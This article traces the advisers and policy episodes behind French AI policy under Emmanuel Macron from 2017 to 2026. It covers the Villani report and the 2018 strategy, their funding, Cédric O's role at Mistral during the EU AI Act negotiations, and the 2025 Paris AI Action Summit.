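# The advisers who shaped French AI policy under Emmanuel Macron, 2017–2026

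## The advisory posts and the national AI strategy of 2018

Emmanuel Macron became president of France in May 2017, and his governments have had a policy on artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the time since. Its four main episodes were the national AI strategy of March 2018, the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act, the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. The president and his ministers did most of the public speaking, while advisers, coordinators, special envoys and ambassadors worked mostly out of public view. The usual account of these years is that French messaging moved away from AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. In this account, it moved towards "action" and digital sovereignty, the ability of France or Europe to use and govern digital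 technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Whether the account is right depends a good deal on France's starting position, which was the 2018 strategy.

### Who decides what

In France the president and the prime minister share executive power. The president, at the Élysée, sets the broad direction and speaks for the country abroad. The prime minister, at Matignon, directs the government and settles disputes between ministries, and the ministers run the administrations that spend the money. Each has a personal staff of advisers (*conseillers*), who write notes, prepare meetings, draft speeches and tell the ministries what the president or minister wants. Advisers cannot sign decrees, commit public money or give civil servants binding orders, so their influence depends on how much the person who appointed them trusts them.

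Élysée advisers have no formal role in approving grants under the AI strategy, though they can contact the officials involved informally. The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, describes the process in its 2025 review of the whole policy, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. The secretariat-general for investment signs the decision. Above €15 million, a committee of senior ministry directors must also approve the grant and the prime minister must consent, which takes several months.

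A junior minister handles digital policy, and the post moves between ministries. According to the Cour des comptes, its title first included "artificial intelligence" in September 2024, when the holder, Clara Chappaz, reported to the minister for higher education; by December she reported to the economy minister. The Assemblée nationale (2025) heard her as minister delegate in March 2025. The post appears to have still been with the economy ministry in 2026, judging by the title that the deputy Antoine Valentin used in a written question to its holder, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. A coordinator within the civil service follows the strategy, and the foreign ministry has a digital ambassador.

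| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Digital adviser, Élysée and Matignon jointly | Cédric O | May 2017 – March 2019 |
| Digital minister | Mounir Mahjoubi | 2017 – March 2019 |
| Digital minister | Cédric O | March 2019 – May 2022 |
| Digital minister | Jean-Noël Barrot, then Marina Ferrari | between May 2022 and September 2024 |
| Digital minister | Clara Chappaz | from September 2024 |
| Strategy coordinator | Bertrand Pailhès | 2018 – November 2019 |
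| Strategy coordinator | Renaud Vedel, then Guillaume Avrin | from March 2020 |
| Digital ambassador | Henri Verdier | earlier holder |
| Digital ambassador | Adrien Abecassis | from August 2026 |

Cédric O stands out in this list because he advised the president and the prime minister at the same time, which removed one of the usual sources of disagreement between the two offices. He advised on digital affairs and the state's shareholdings in companies. According to his biography at the Prairie Institute, a Paris AI research centre, he had advised Pierre Moscovici at the economy ministry, worked for the aerospace group Safran, helped to found Macron's movement En Marche and served as treasurer of the 2017 campaign.

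Cédric O testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, after he had co-founded the AI company Mistral AI and then another start-up. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he ranked the flat tax on capital income as the most important decision for French technology in Macron's two terms. He pointed out that yearly investment in French start-ups rose from €2 billion in 2016 to about €15 billion in 2022. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, was not persuaded, and asked what the tax had done for sovereignty if the start-ups spent the money on American cloud services. Her question was reasonable, and the rise in investment alone cannot show that the tax caused it. Still, his answer, though given in hindsight, suggests that he put private capital first and expected independence to follow from the growth of large European companies.

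### The Villani mission

The advice behind the 2018 strategy came mainly from outside the president's staff. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to lead a mission on AI from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. In his report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), Villani (2018) lists six colleagues. Four came from the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital questions. The other two were a researcher from Inria, the national computer science institute, and an armaments engineer. The foreword thanks Mahjoubi, then the digital minister, for fully supporting the initial directions, but does not mention O. Advisers are rarely thanked publicly, so the omission proves little, but it leaves O's part in the report undocumented.

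Villani drew on the *France IA* report begun under an earlier digital minister, Axelle Lemaire, on a parliamentary report of March 2017, and on work by the data protection authority. His team also consulted hundreds of experts and, through an online platform, thousands of citizens.

Data came first among Villani's proposals. He wanted companies to pool their data, the state to open some privately held data case by case, and citizens to be able to move their data from one service to another. The official summary, Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), argues that most uses of AI depend on available data, and that Europe would not necessarily win its place with a "European Google" and had to invent its own model. Villani wanted public effort to go to four sectors: health, the environment, transport, and defence and security.

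For research, he proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a supercomputer for researchers, and better careers in public laboratories to slow departures to industry. He wanted three times as many people trained in AI and a public laboratory to study how jobs would change. He also asked for a platform to measure the environmental impact of digital tools and for AI that consumes less energy. On ethics, he recommended audits of AI systems, research into explaining their results, ethics courses for engineers, and an assessment of discriminatory effects. He wanted an interministerial coordinator to see that these proposals were carried out.

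### What Macron took from the report

Macron announced the strategy on 29 March 2018 during a day of debates at the Collège de France in Paris. Cassard's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) links the event to the publication of Villani's report. According to Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence*, the promise was €1.5 billion of public money over five years, with another €500 million from private sources, and Inria would lead the research programme. The strategy had four priorities: research and higher education, open data, support for the sectors most exposed to AI, and an ethical framework.

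The strategy closely followed the report. The institutes, the supercomputer, the four sectors, the coordinator and a platform for health data all went ahead. Where Macron departed from the advice, he usually asked for less. Villani recalled in 2019 that he had recommended tripling or quadrupling the number of AI students and that the government chose to double it. Macron also disliked a grand plan for every company and administration, and preferred to fund a set of flagship projects. Both details come from the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), the record of a hearing eighteen months after the speech.

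France would probably have adopted some kind of AI strategy without Villani. Several countries had begun to write one in the mid-2010s, and Philippe commissioned the mission to prepare one. Pailhès told the same hearing that researchers had already been brought together during the groundwork of 2017 to work out whether they needed institutes, chairs or computing power. He also mentioned that several reports had recommended the health data platform. Villani's influence is clearer in the form the measures took, above all in the institutes, which carry the name he gave them (3IA, for *instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*). The Cour des comptes reviewed his recommendations in 2025 and judged that about a third had still largely to be carried out.

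### A coordinator without authority

Pailhès was the first person given the job of putting the speech into practice. The auditors date the first coordinator's term from February 2018, but Pailhès said in September 2019 that he had arrived a little over a year before. He told the Assemblée nationale that five ministries or policy areas (research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration) had teams of five to ten people each. He said he brought the teams together, checked that they did what the government had announced, helped where preparation was slow, and took on "orphan" subjects such as ethics, which had no ministry. He tracked the work in a spreadsheet of about sixty lines.

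The same hearing also showed the limits of his role. He had very little say in choosing the research chairs. He could not count the students specialising in AI, let alone make universities train more of them, because universities run their own affairs. Nor did he control the school curriculum, which a partly independent council sets. Ministries did not always tell him about their latest decisions, and some began AI projects without consulting him. Villani, who chaired much of the session, spoke of the lack of effective and coercive levers over university courses.

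Pailhès said that one of his first aims was a policy solid enough for the ministries to carry out regardless of the ministers' private staffs and the political calendar. He knew that the strategy depended on the president's backing, and he was trying to ensure that it could continue without it.

His position in the administration gave him little help with that. He worked in the interministerial digital directorate, a service of the prime minister, until his term ended in November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the coordination to the enterprise directorate of the economy ministry, arguing that industry and the spread of AI through the economy now mattered more. The coordinator there had essentially one deputy. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies directly involved in the first phase, some without a clearly defined role. The auditors recommended abolishing the coordination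 and creating a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025. It would have a real team, control of the budget and authority over the other bodies, powers the first coordinator had not had seven years earlier.

### The money and the changing aims

In the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the state planned to spend €1,527 million and committed €1,272 million, moving some money between headings. The Cour des comptes reconstructed the figures below.

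| First phase, 2018–2022 (€ million) | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |

Research did better than planned. It got four 3IA institutes with 150 chairs and the Jean Zay supercomputer, which opened in 2019 and had more than doubled in power by 2022. The auditors credit the priority given to research with keeping France from falling behind. O, who had recently left his post as adviser, presented the economic part of the strategy with Economy Minister Bruno Le Maire in July 2019. It received less than a third of its planned money. Higher education below the doctorate got nothing, though Villani had made training one of his main demands.

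These figures are less reliable than they appear. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing consistent accounts for the auditors because the money came from existing programmes, and nobody had tracked how much of it went to AI. The auditors could not establish a reliable figure for the promised private funding.

The government announced a second phase in November 2021 and mostly carried it out from 2023. The stated aim was now to spread AI through the economy. The state had promised €1.5 billion but budgeted €1,055 million, about 30 per cent less. By June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million, or 35 per cent of the commitments. Two-thirds of the budgeted money went to research and higher education, while direct help for companies to adopt AI got €10 million, or one per cent. This split is hard to defend given the phase's aim, and the auditors concluded that the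 hoped-for acceleration had not taken place.

The government had launched this phase without evaluating the first, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 disrupted its plans. Officials added generative AI as a fourth priority and cut other schemes to help pay for it. Even a wide consultation of scientists for the phase's main research programme had not identified generative AI as a priority. The auditors credit the redirected effort with results, counting about ten French generative AI companies, up from one at the start of 2023.

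Macron announced a third phase of the strategy in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its four priorities were computing infrastructure, talent, faster use of AI, and trustworthy AI. A further plan in July 2025 aimed for all large French groups, 80 per cent of small and medium-sized firms, and half of the very smallest firms to be using AI by 2030. The Cour des comptes found that the funding announced for this phase was well below that of the earlier phases.

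The government's press kit for the new phase, the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), puts investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. That is close to the €2.58 billion the state planned for the first two phases, but by the middle of 2025 the state had committed about €2.1 billion and paid out less than that.

### Sovereignty, ethics and catastrophic risk in 2018

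Ethics was prominent in the strategy from the beginning. The strategy's English name was "AI for Humanity", and ethics was one of Macron's four priorities. One of the six parts of Villani's report covered ethics, and another covered inclusion and diversity. Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale that the government's two main objectives were to keep the economic value of AI in France and to develop an ethical model that set Europe apart from Asia and North America. But none of the auditors' five budget headings is for ethics, and the ethics axis relied on diplomacy and pilot projects. Its flagship was the Global Partnership on AI, a Franco-Canadian initiative that would supply governments with independent expertise. Pailhès likened it to the UN's climate panel.

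Sovereignty was also an aim of the strategy, but a less prominent one. Villani warned that the countries leading in AI would capture much of the value of the systems they transformed and control those systems, leaving other countries less independent. He complained that France's domestic intelligence service used software from the American company Palantir. Pailhès listed the protection of sovereignty as an objective, but among those "probably less central" to the strategy. At the same time, the government was courting Google, Facebook and DeepMind to open or enlarge laboratories in Paris. Pailhès defended this by arguing that these companies would hire French researchers anyway, and that it was better for the researchers to stay in Paris.

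The health data platform, one of the strategy's projects, caused the first serious dispute over sovereignty. It opened early, in April 2020, and stored its data on a large American company's cloud. In October the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, found that it could not entirely rule out requests for the data from American intelligence services. The government promised to move the data to a European host within two years but missed the deadline.

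Catastrophic risk received little attention in Villani's report or the 2018 strategy. In his introduction, Villani mentions fears about all-powerful AI alongside "the myth of the Singularity", the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control. In his table of contents, the entries under a heading on how to keep control are predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Macron's four priorities do not include catastrophic risk. The concerns in 2018 were economic value and ethics, so if French policy later moved away from safety, it was not abandoning a position taken that year.

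The government did fund safety in the narrower, engineering sense. One of the two AI "grand challenges" it chose in July 2018 was to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable, and that challenge funded a library of more than a hundred software components for industry. A €73 million research programme, designed from late 2021, came closer to addressing the larger worry. The Cour des comptes records that one reason for the programme's work on trustworthy AI was to control the "risk of runaway".

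## Cédric O, Mistral AI and the French position on the EU AI Act

The 2018 strategy dealt mostly with spending and included little on legal requirements for companies that build AI. The European Commission proposed such requirements in April 2021 in the AI Act. Over the next three years, France helped draft rules for general-purpose AI, then opposed binding rules, and finally accepted them. Cédric O was digital minister when the negotiation began. By the time it ended, he had co-founded Mistral AI, a Paris developer of general-purpose models with a direct interest in the result.

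| Date | The AI Act | Cédric O |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Digital minister |
| May 2022 | France, chairing the Council, circulates articles on general-purpose AI | Leaves the government |
| April 2023 | The Parliament is preparing its position | Co-founds Mistral and advises it on public affairs |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts rules for foundation models | At Mistral |
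| September 2023 | Talks between the institutions continue | Joins the government's AI commission |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct | At Mistral |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | At Mistral |
| February 2024 | France accepts the text | Ends his advisory role at Mistral |

### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Companies had to tell users when they were dealing with a chatbot, and most other software faced no new duties. General-purpose models were hard to classify this way because their developers often cannot know how customers will use them.

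France chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate, in the first half of 2022, and in May it circulated draft articles to fill the gap on general-purpose systems. Under these articles, the developer of such a system would have had to meet several of the high-risk requirements if customers might use it for a high-risk purpose, unless the developer ruled out such uses. The member states kept the idea in the common position they adopted that December, six days after ChatGPT came out, but left the details for later.

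The Parliament went further in June 2023. Its text imposed duties on developers of "foundation models", the usual name at the time for general-purpose models, regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test and document their models, and register them in a European database.

In November France, Germany and Italy answered with a joint paper. They argued that the risk lay in how AI was applied, not in the technology itself, and they proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and where they failed, and would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code.

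The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Parliament kept binding duties on models. France and its partners obtained lighter duties for most models, further relief for open-source ones, and codes of practice that developers could use to show compliance. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, said that France would check whether the compromise preserved Europe's capacity to develop its own AI. Three days after the deal, Macron argued more bluntly in a speech in Toulouse that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, while the British would have no such rules for foundation models.

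The national digital and postal commission (CSNP), which advises the French parliament on digital policy and draws most of its members from it, was less hostile. In January 2024 it recommended continuing the negotiations to reach balanced rules that provided transparency and protection (CSNP, 2024). On 2 February 2024 France joined the other member states in approving the text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations phased in over several years (Ho-Dac, 2024, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*).

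### The training threshold

The final Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every developer must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation and provide information to the companies that build on their models, but open-source developers are exempt from these two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

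The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take nearly ten months to perform that many.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, it must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Commission may place a smaller model in the same class, based partly on how many users it has, and may change the threshold as the technology develops.

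These terms were fairly comfortable for Mistral at the time. Outside estimates in late 2023 put OpenAI's GPT-4 above the threshold and Mistral's published models well below it. Mistral also released its early models openly, which its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) as a technique for displacing established companies. The relief for open-source developers therefore suited Mistral's strategy, though it also suited many researchers and smaller companies.

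### O's move to Mistral

Mistral grew partly out of a plan for an AI non-profit backed by the French state, which Samuelian-Werve, a co-founder of the health insurer Alan, proposed to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel in the summer of 2022. He then joined Mensch and two engineers from Meta, and the group dropped the non-profit idea, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). The article reports that O, Samuelian-Werve and another Alan co-founder became advisers and major shareholders.

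Mensch dates the company's founding to 28 April 2023, eleven months after O left the government. Mensch named two co-founders to the deputies, the engineers Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. O testified under oath that he was a co-founder, but his job was in public affairs. According to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), he owned his shares through Nopeunteo, a consulting company he had set up in July 2022 as its only shareholder.

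Former ministers who want to work in the private sector within three years of leaving office need an opinion from the HATVP, the authority that checks public officials' interests and their moves to private jobs. It may approve the move, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. It usually attaches conditions, which are not in themselves a sign of suspicion. Of the 641 opinions on job moves that HATVP (2026) counted for 2025, 76.7 per cent were approvals with conditions and 3 per cent were refusals.

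O is accused of taking the knowledge and contacts he gained as a minister to a company with a stake in unfinished legislation. Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy, raised the issue with the authority's president, Jean Maïa, in February 2026. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Latombe describes a former digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. He did not name anyone, but the description fits O. Latombe saw a risk that such a person would reuse privileged information in a sector that was only beginning to be regulated, and said that some of the authority's decisions could seem too permissive.

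Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions, and said that a newly adopted inspection plan would help it do so. His answer implies that the authority had attached conditions to O's move and had trouble monitoring them, but it does not establish that O broke any. The HATVP had confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, which is not a finding of misconduct either. Latombe's complaint concerned lobbying in Brussels, so it does not show that O lobbied his former colleagues in Paris.

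O did have an official way to advise the government, which appointed him and Mensch to its new AI commission in September 2023. The commission dealt with national strategy, not the Act, but the government was still taking advice on AI from two Mistral shareholders while it was deciding how far European law should bind companies like Mistral. Their expertise was a good reason to consult them, but the government could have done so without making them members.

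O's advisory role ended in February 2024, the month France accepted the Act. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's current head of public affairs, joined that month after seven years at Twitter and two at a betting company, according to her OECD profile.

### O's account under oath

The conflict of interest came up again in O's testimony to the parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. Chatelain, the rapporteur, remarked that people do not speak in quite the same way for the state as for a company. O answered that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it. Several claims in his account of the Act, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), can be checked against the drafts and the final text.

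O mainly argued that the law should regulate uses. He borrowed an example from the engineer Luc Julia, saying that nobody regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them. His description of the Act is largely right, since its duties on general-purpose models apply regardless of use and depart from the 2021 approach, which he called very balanced. But the departure was not necessarily a mistake. Chatelain objected that a hammer does not choose where to strike, whereas an algorithm selects what people see. Regulating uses alone would also be difficult in practice, because thousands of companies may build on one model and few of them can inspect it or repair a fault in it.

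Mensch's testimony, given the day before, makes O's position harder to defend. He accused an American competitor of marketing through fear, but he also said that models from all the main developers were getting predictably better at finding software vulnerabilities. If so, a model can acquire a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen a use for it, and a law that regulates only uses would not apply until later.

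O's dates are less accurate. He said the provisions he objected to arrived in September 2023, after an open letter associated with Elon Musk had prompted the Commission to regulate large models. The French presidency had proposed duties for general-purpose systems ten months before that letter appeared in March 2023, and the Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models by June 2023. The September date fits better if O meant only the separate treatment of the most powerful models, which negotiators took up that autumn. In that case he was objecting to the threshold rather than to regulating models, yet he told the deputies that the problem was regulating "the technology itself".

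The Act requires notification when the computing power used to train a language model passes a certain threshold, but the developer does not have to wait for permission before training or selling the model. O wrongly told Chatelain that the developer must seek authorisation at that point. The difference matters a good deal for a young company, because a regulator who must authorise a model can delay it indefinitely.

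Some of his examples fail for a similar reason. O complained that the Act treats computing power the same whether Météo-France uses it to study clouds or a company uses it to make products for children. But the Act's model rules cover only general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather is not covered, however much computing power was used to train it. He also said he would accept strong obligations for companies with very many users, as in the Digital Services Act, which he had negotiated as minister. The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider the number of users.

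O had a better case on the burden for small companies. He said Mistral could afford to comply, but founders of new AI companies would spend their money on lawyers. Mensch made the same argument, saying that Mistral had five compliance staff, out of about 1,000 employees, to handle the AI Act, data protection and copyright together. He found this tiresome but manageable, but thought it would frighten a first-time founder. Few first-time founders will soon train a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but O expects such training to become steadily easier. The Commission would then have to raise the threshold if it wanted to spare them.

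O claims that he never changed his mind. The French draft of May 2022, from his last month in office, gives this some support because it tied developers' duties to possible high-risk uses. But the draft is weak evidence either way, because a country that chairs the Council has to broker a text that others can accept, and that text may not reflect its own minister's views.

### Did Mistral move the French government?

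The suspicion that Mistral influenced the French position rests largely on timing. In 2022 France circulated proposed duties for general-purpose AI. By late 2023 it had a promising French company in that market and wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. O acknowledged in his testimony that Mistral had voiced scepticism about regulating the technology itself, which the joint paper also argued against.

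But France had its own reasons for this position. Since 2018 it had wanted to keep the economic value of AI in the country. The argument for regulating uses of AI was the founding idea of the Commission's proposal, which was published two years before Mistral was founded. Germany and Italy also signed the same paper. Germany had an AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no developer of comparable standing.

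Mensch portrayed Mistral to the deputies as a company with little power over legislation. He said that new rules set off a contest between lobbyists, which the Americans win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels. He has an interest in saying so, and his remark does not cover Paris, where Mistral had a former minister and no domestic rival of its size. Nobody at the hearing asked him about the 2023 talks.

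Macron made Mistral a standard-bearer of French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), and the French state holds an indirect stake in the company. At a conference in California in November 2026, an interviewer called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked how it would fare under Marine Le Pen. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) reports that Mensch rejected the description and said Macron had been "very helpful", in the way that the American president promotes American technology.

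The comparison is fair up to a point, and Mistral's accounts partly support his claim of independence. Mensch estimated in May that French public bodies provided about 10 per cent of Mistral's software revenue. But presidents who promote a company have a reason to listen when it complains about a law, whether or not it depends on government contracts.

On this evidence, Mistral probably strengthened a preference the government already had. It gave ministers a specific company to defend, which may have mattered more than anything O said to them. Without Mistral, France would probably still have argued for light rules, but it would have had less reason to hold out against its partners over the treatment of foundation models. No public record shows a French official changing position because of O's advice.

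### The revision of the Act

France kept pressing for lighter rules after O left his post at Mistral. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from August 2026. The next day, the Commission proposed a longer delay in an "omnibus" bill to simplify European digital law. By the end of May 2026, Europe was postponing the obligations until December 2027, according to a headline in ActuIA's *Ethics, Trust & Regulation*.

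The delay fits poorly with France's 2023 argument that the law should govern the applications of AI, because the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that does so most directly.

O told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially where children were concerned. His new company sells educational AI products directly to parents, and he said that the rules were not good for his business but that it was normal for them to apply. He also thought that some high-risk rules should be stricter. He was undecided on the rest of the omnibus. He said that companies suffered from contradictions between the AI Act and data protection law, but he did not know whether the proposed changes would resolve them. Chatelain had just returned from Brussels, where the people she met feared that the changes would create more legal uncertainty than they removed.

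The rules that France resisted have stayed on schedule. The duties on general-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

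## The AI commission and the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

While negotiators in Brussels were still debating general-purpose models, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a commission to advise on a new national AI strategy. It started work on 19 September 2023, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. In February 2025, Bouverot ran the Paris AI Action Summit, whose agenda closely followed the commission's report.

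### The commission and its €27 billion plan

The commission's fifteen members included Mensch and O of Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. Others included public-sector researchers, a law professor, a trade unionist and Martin Tisné, from philanthropy. None was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, and LeCun had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. According to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the members served in a personal capacity, and the recommendations represented a majority consensus.

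They gave Macron the report on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Its 25 recommendations would cost €27 billion over five years. Aghion told members of parliament that France had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024) records. The commission was therefore asking for roughly thirteen times as much public money a year.

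| Selected recommendations | Cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| European chips suited to AI | 7,700 |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
| Health data and care | 3,000 |
| Use of AI across the economy | 2,600 |
| AI in higher education | 1,200 |
| Computing centres | 1,000 |
| Diplomacy for global AI governance | 300 |
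| Evaluation of AI systems | 15 |

The commission also wanted a €10 billion "France & AI" fund of private and public money, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, and fewer prior authorisations for using health data. It proposed less paperwork and better pay for public AI researchers.

The government did not adopt the budget, and it gave the next phase of the strategy less money than the earlier phases. In February 2025 the deputy Sophia Chikirou had to ask Bouverot twice what had become of the recommendations. Bouverot answered that the government had already taken up some and that she hoped the others would follow at the summit and afterwards.

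### The growth estimate

The commission's best-known estimate was that AI could raise France's yearly GDP by €250 to €420 billion after ten years. It reached this range by analogy with earlier technologies. If AI did as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year. If AI only matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the rise would be 0.8 points. The commission applied these gains to expected French growth of 1.35 per cent a year.

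A GDP of about €2.8 trillion growing at 1.35 per cent a year would reach about €3.2 trillion after ten years. Raising annual growth by 0.8 percentage points would add roughly €260 billion to that total, and raising it by 1.3 points would add roughly €435 billion.

The calculation does not use any measurements of AI itself. Even the lower figure depends on AI matching one of the great productivity booms of the past century. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who worked from estimates of the tasks AI can perform, published a far smaller figure in 2024. The commission warned that the gain would be temporary, ending once companies everywhere had adopted AI. It thought AI might also raise growth permanently by speeding up research, but it did not try to estimate that effect.

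Its evidence on jobs was more direct. In data from the national statistics office, employment grew faster in French companies that adopted AI than in those that didn't, though the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. But the data end in 2021, before generative AI spread.

### What the commission said about catastrophic risk

The commission said that today's AI would not end humanity. It considered an existential threat hypothetical, and wrote that such prospects could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But its chart of risks included biosecurity, cyber terrorism and "critical emergent behavior". It also argued that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new dangers early, though it allocated about one euro in every 1,800 of its budget to evaluation.

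The commission made stronger claims about misuse than the evidence supported. It wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did, but it cited only one study, by the RAND Corporation, which could test only the models of the time. It also saw no sign that AI would permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, a view that is hard to reconcile with Mensch's later testimony on software vulnerabilities.

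### From the report to the summit

Bouverot had spent twenty years at Orange and then led the GSMA, the world association of mobile operators. She co-founded a foundation on the social effects of AI in 2017 and also advised technology companies, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. The French United Nations association notes that Macron put her in charge of the summit in March 2024, the month she delivered the report (AFNU, 2025).

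The British government had started the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting on the safety of frontier models. South Korea hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised in Seoul to publish their plans for managing severe risks in time for the Paris summit.

France had wanted the summit to cover more than safety from the start. The commission complained that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley, and approved of France's emphasis there on the benefits of AI. Macron already had a general preference for a broader summit, which Bouverot turned into a programme. Much of that programme came from the commission's report, which had proposed that the summit found a World AI Organization and make progress in four other areas. The summit's five working tracks closely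 match these proposals.

| Track | Envoy | The commission's proposal for the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A World AI Organization |
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | AI for the common good, with computing power for developing countries |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | An open ecosystem with shared data |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | An international study of AI's effects on jobs |
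| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Common standards and evaluation methods for safety |

The plan for the organisation itself was dropped. The commission had proposed a treaty giving it the power to set binding standards, with companies, researchers and other private members holding half the seats. By February 2025 the summit's organisers had concluded that a single governance initiative was "not the answer", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

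### Bouverot's case for an "action" summit

Bouverot explained the change to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale five days before the summit. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she said the aim after Bletchley was to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also had an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She wanted a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, built on smaller, open-source models for specific uses, which would need less energy and computing power.

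She thought that people who tried AI would fear it less and see that it was a tool, not science fiction. Trying AI may ease fears about chatbots at work but reveals little about the risks discussed at Bletchley, such as whether someone could misuse a more capable system or lose control of it. She did not raise those risks at the hearing.

In *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, an article published in the week of the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the worries that AI provokes. She proposed remedies for the concentration of power and for energy use, but none for loss of control, and she warned Europe against "excessive caution". In her speech opening the summit on 10 February, she concentrated on the environment and called AI's current trajectory unsustainable.

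Two events in January 2025 strengthened the economic argument. President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for American data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. In his foreword to the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the prime minister wrote that DeepSeek had restarted the race and that France could not let itself be left behind.

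### Safety as a part of trust

Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, ran the track that included safety. His group worked on malicious use, cyberattacks, manipulated information and discrimination, and planned to review the companies' voluntary commitments. The organisers described safety as central to trust, which they considered a condition for public interest AI. On the second day, 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts were due to rehearse their response to cyberattacks involving AI systems.

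The most lasting safety measure was INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government created at the end of January 2025. It brings together teams from existing bodies, including Inria, the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory. Their job is to test models for security risks, check whether they comply with the AI Act and help the authorities that supervise the market.

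A deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, asked what resources INESIA would have and whether it might end up as a small observatory without influence. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, replied that the government had chosen to pool existing institutes to avoid the cost of a new one. Her answer, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), includes no budget figure. Britain had launched its equivalent with £100 million. The French design was consistent with the advice of the commission, which had opposed concentrating enforcement of the AI Act in a single "AI Safety Office" and had asked for very little money for evaluation. INESIA did give France a place among the national safety institutes that were starting to share their methods.

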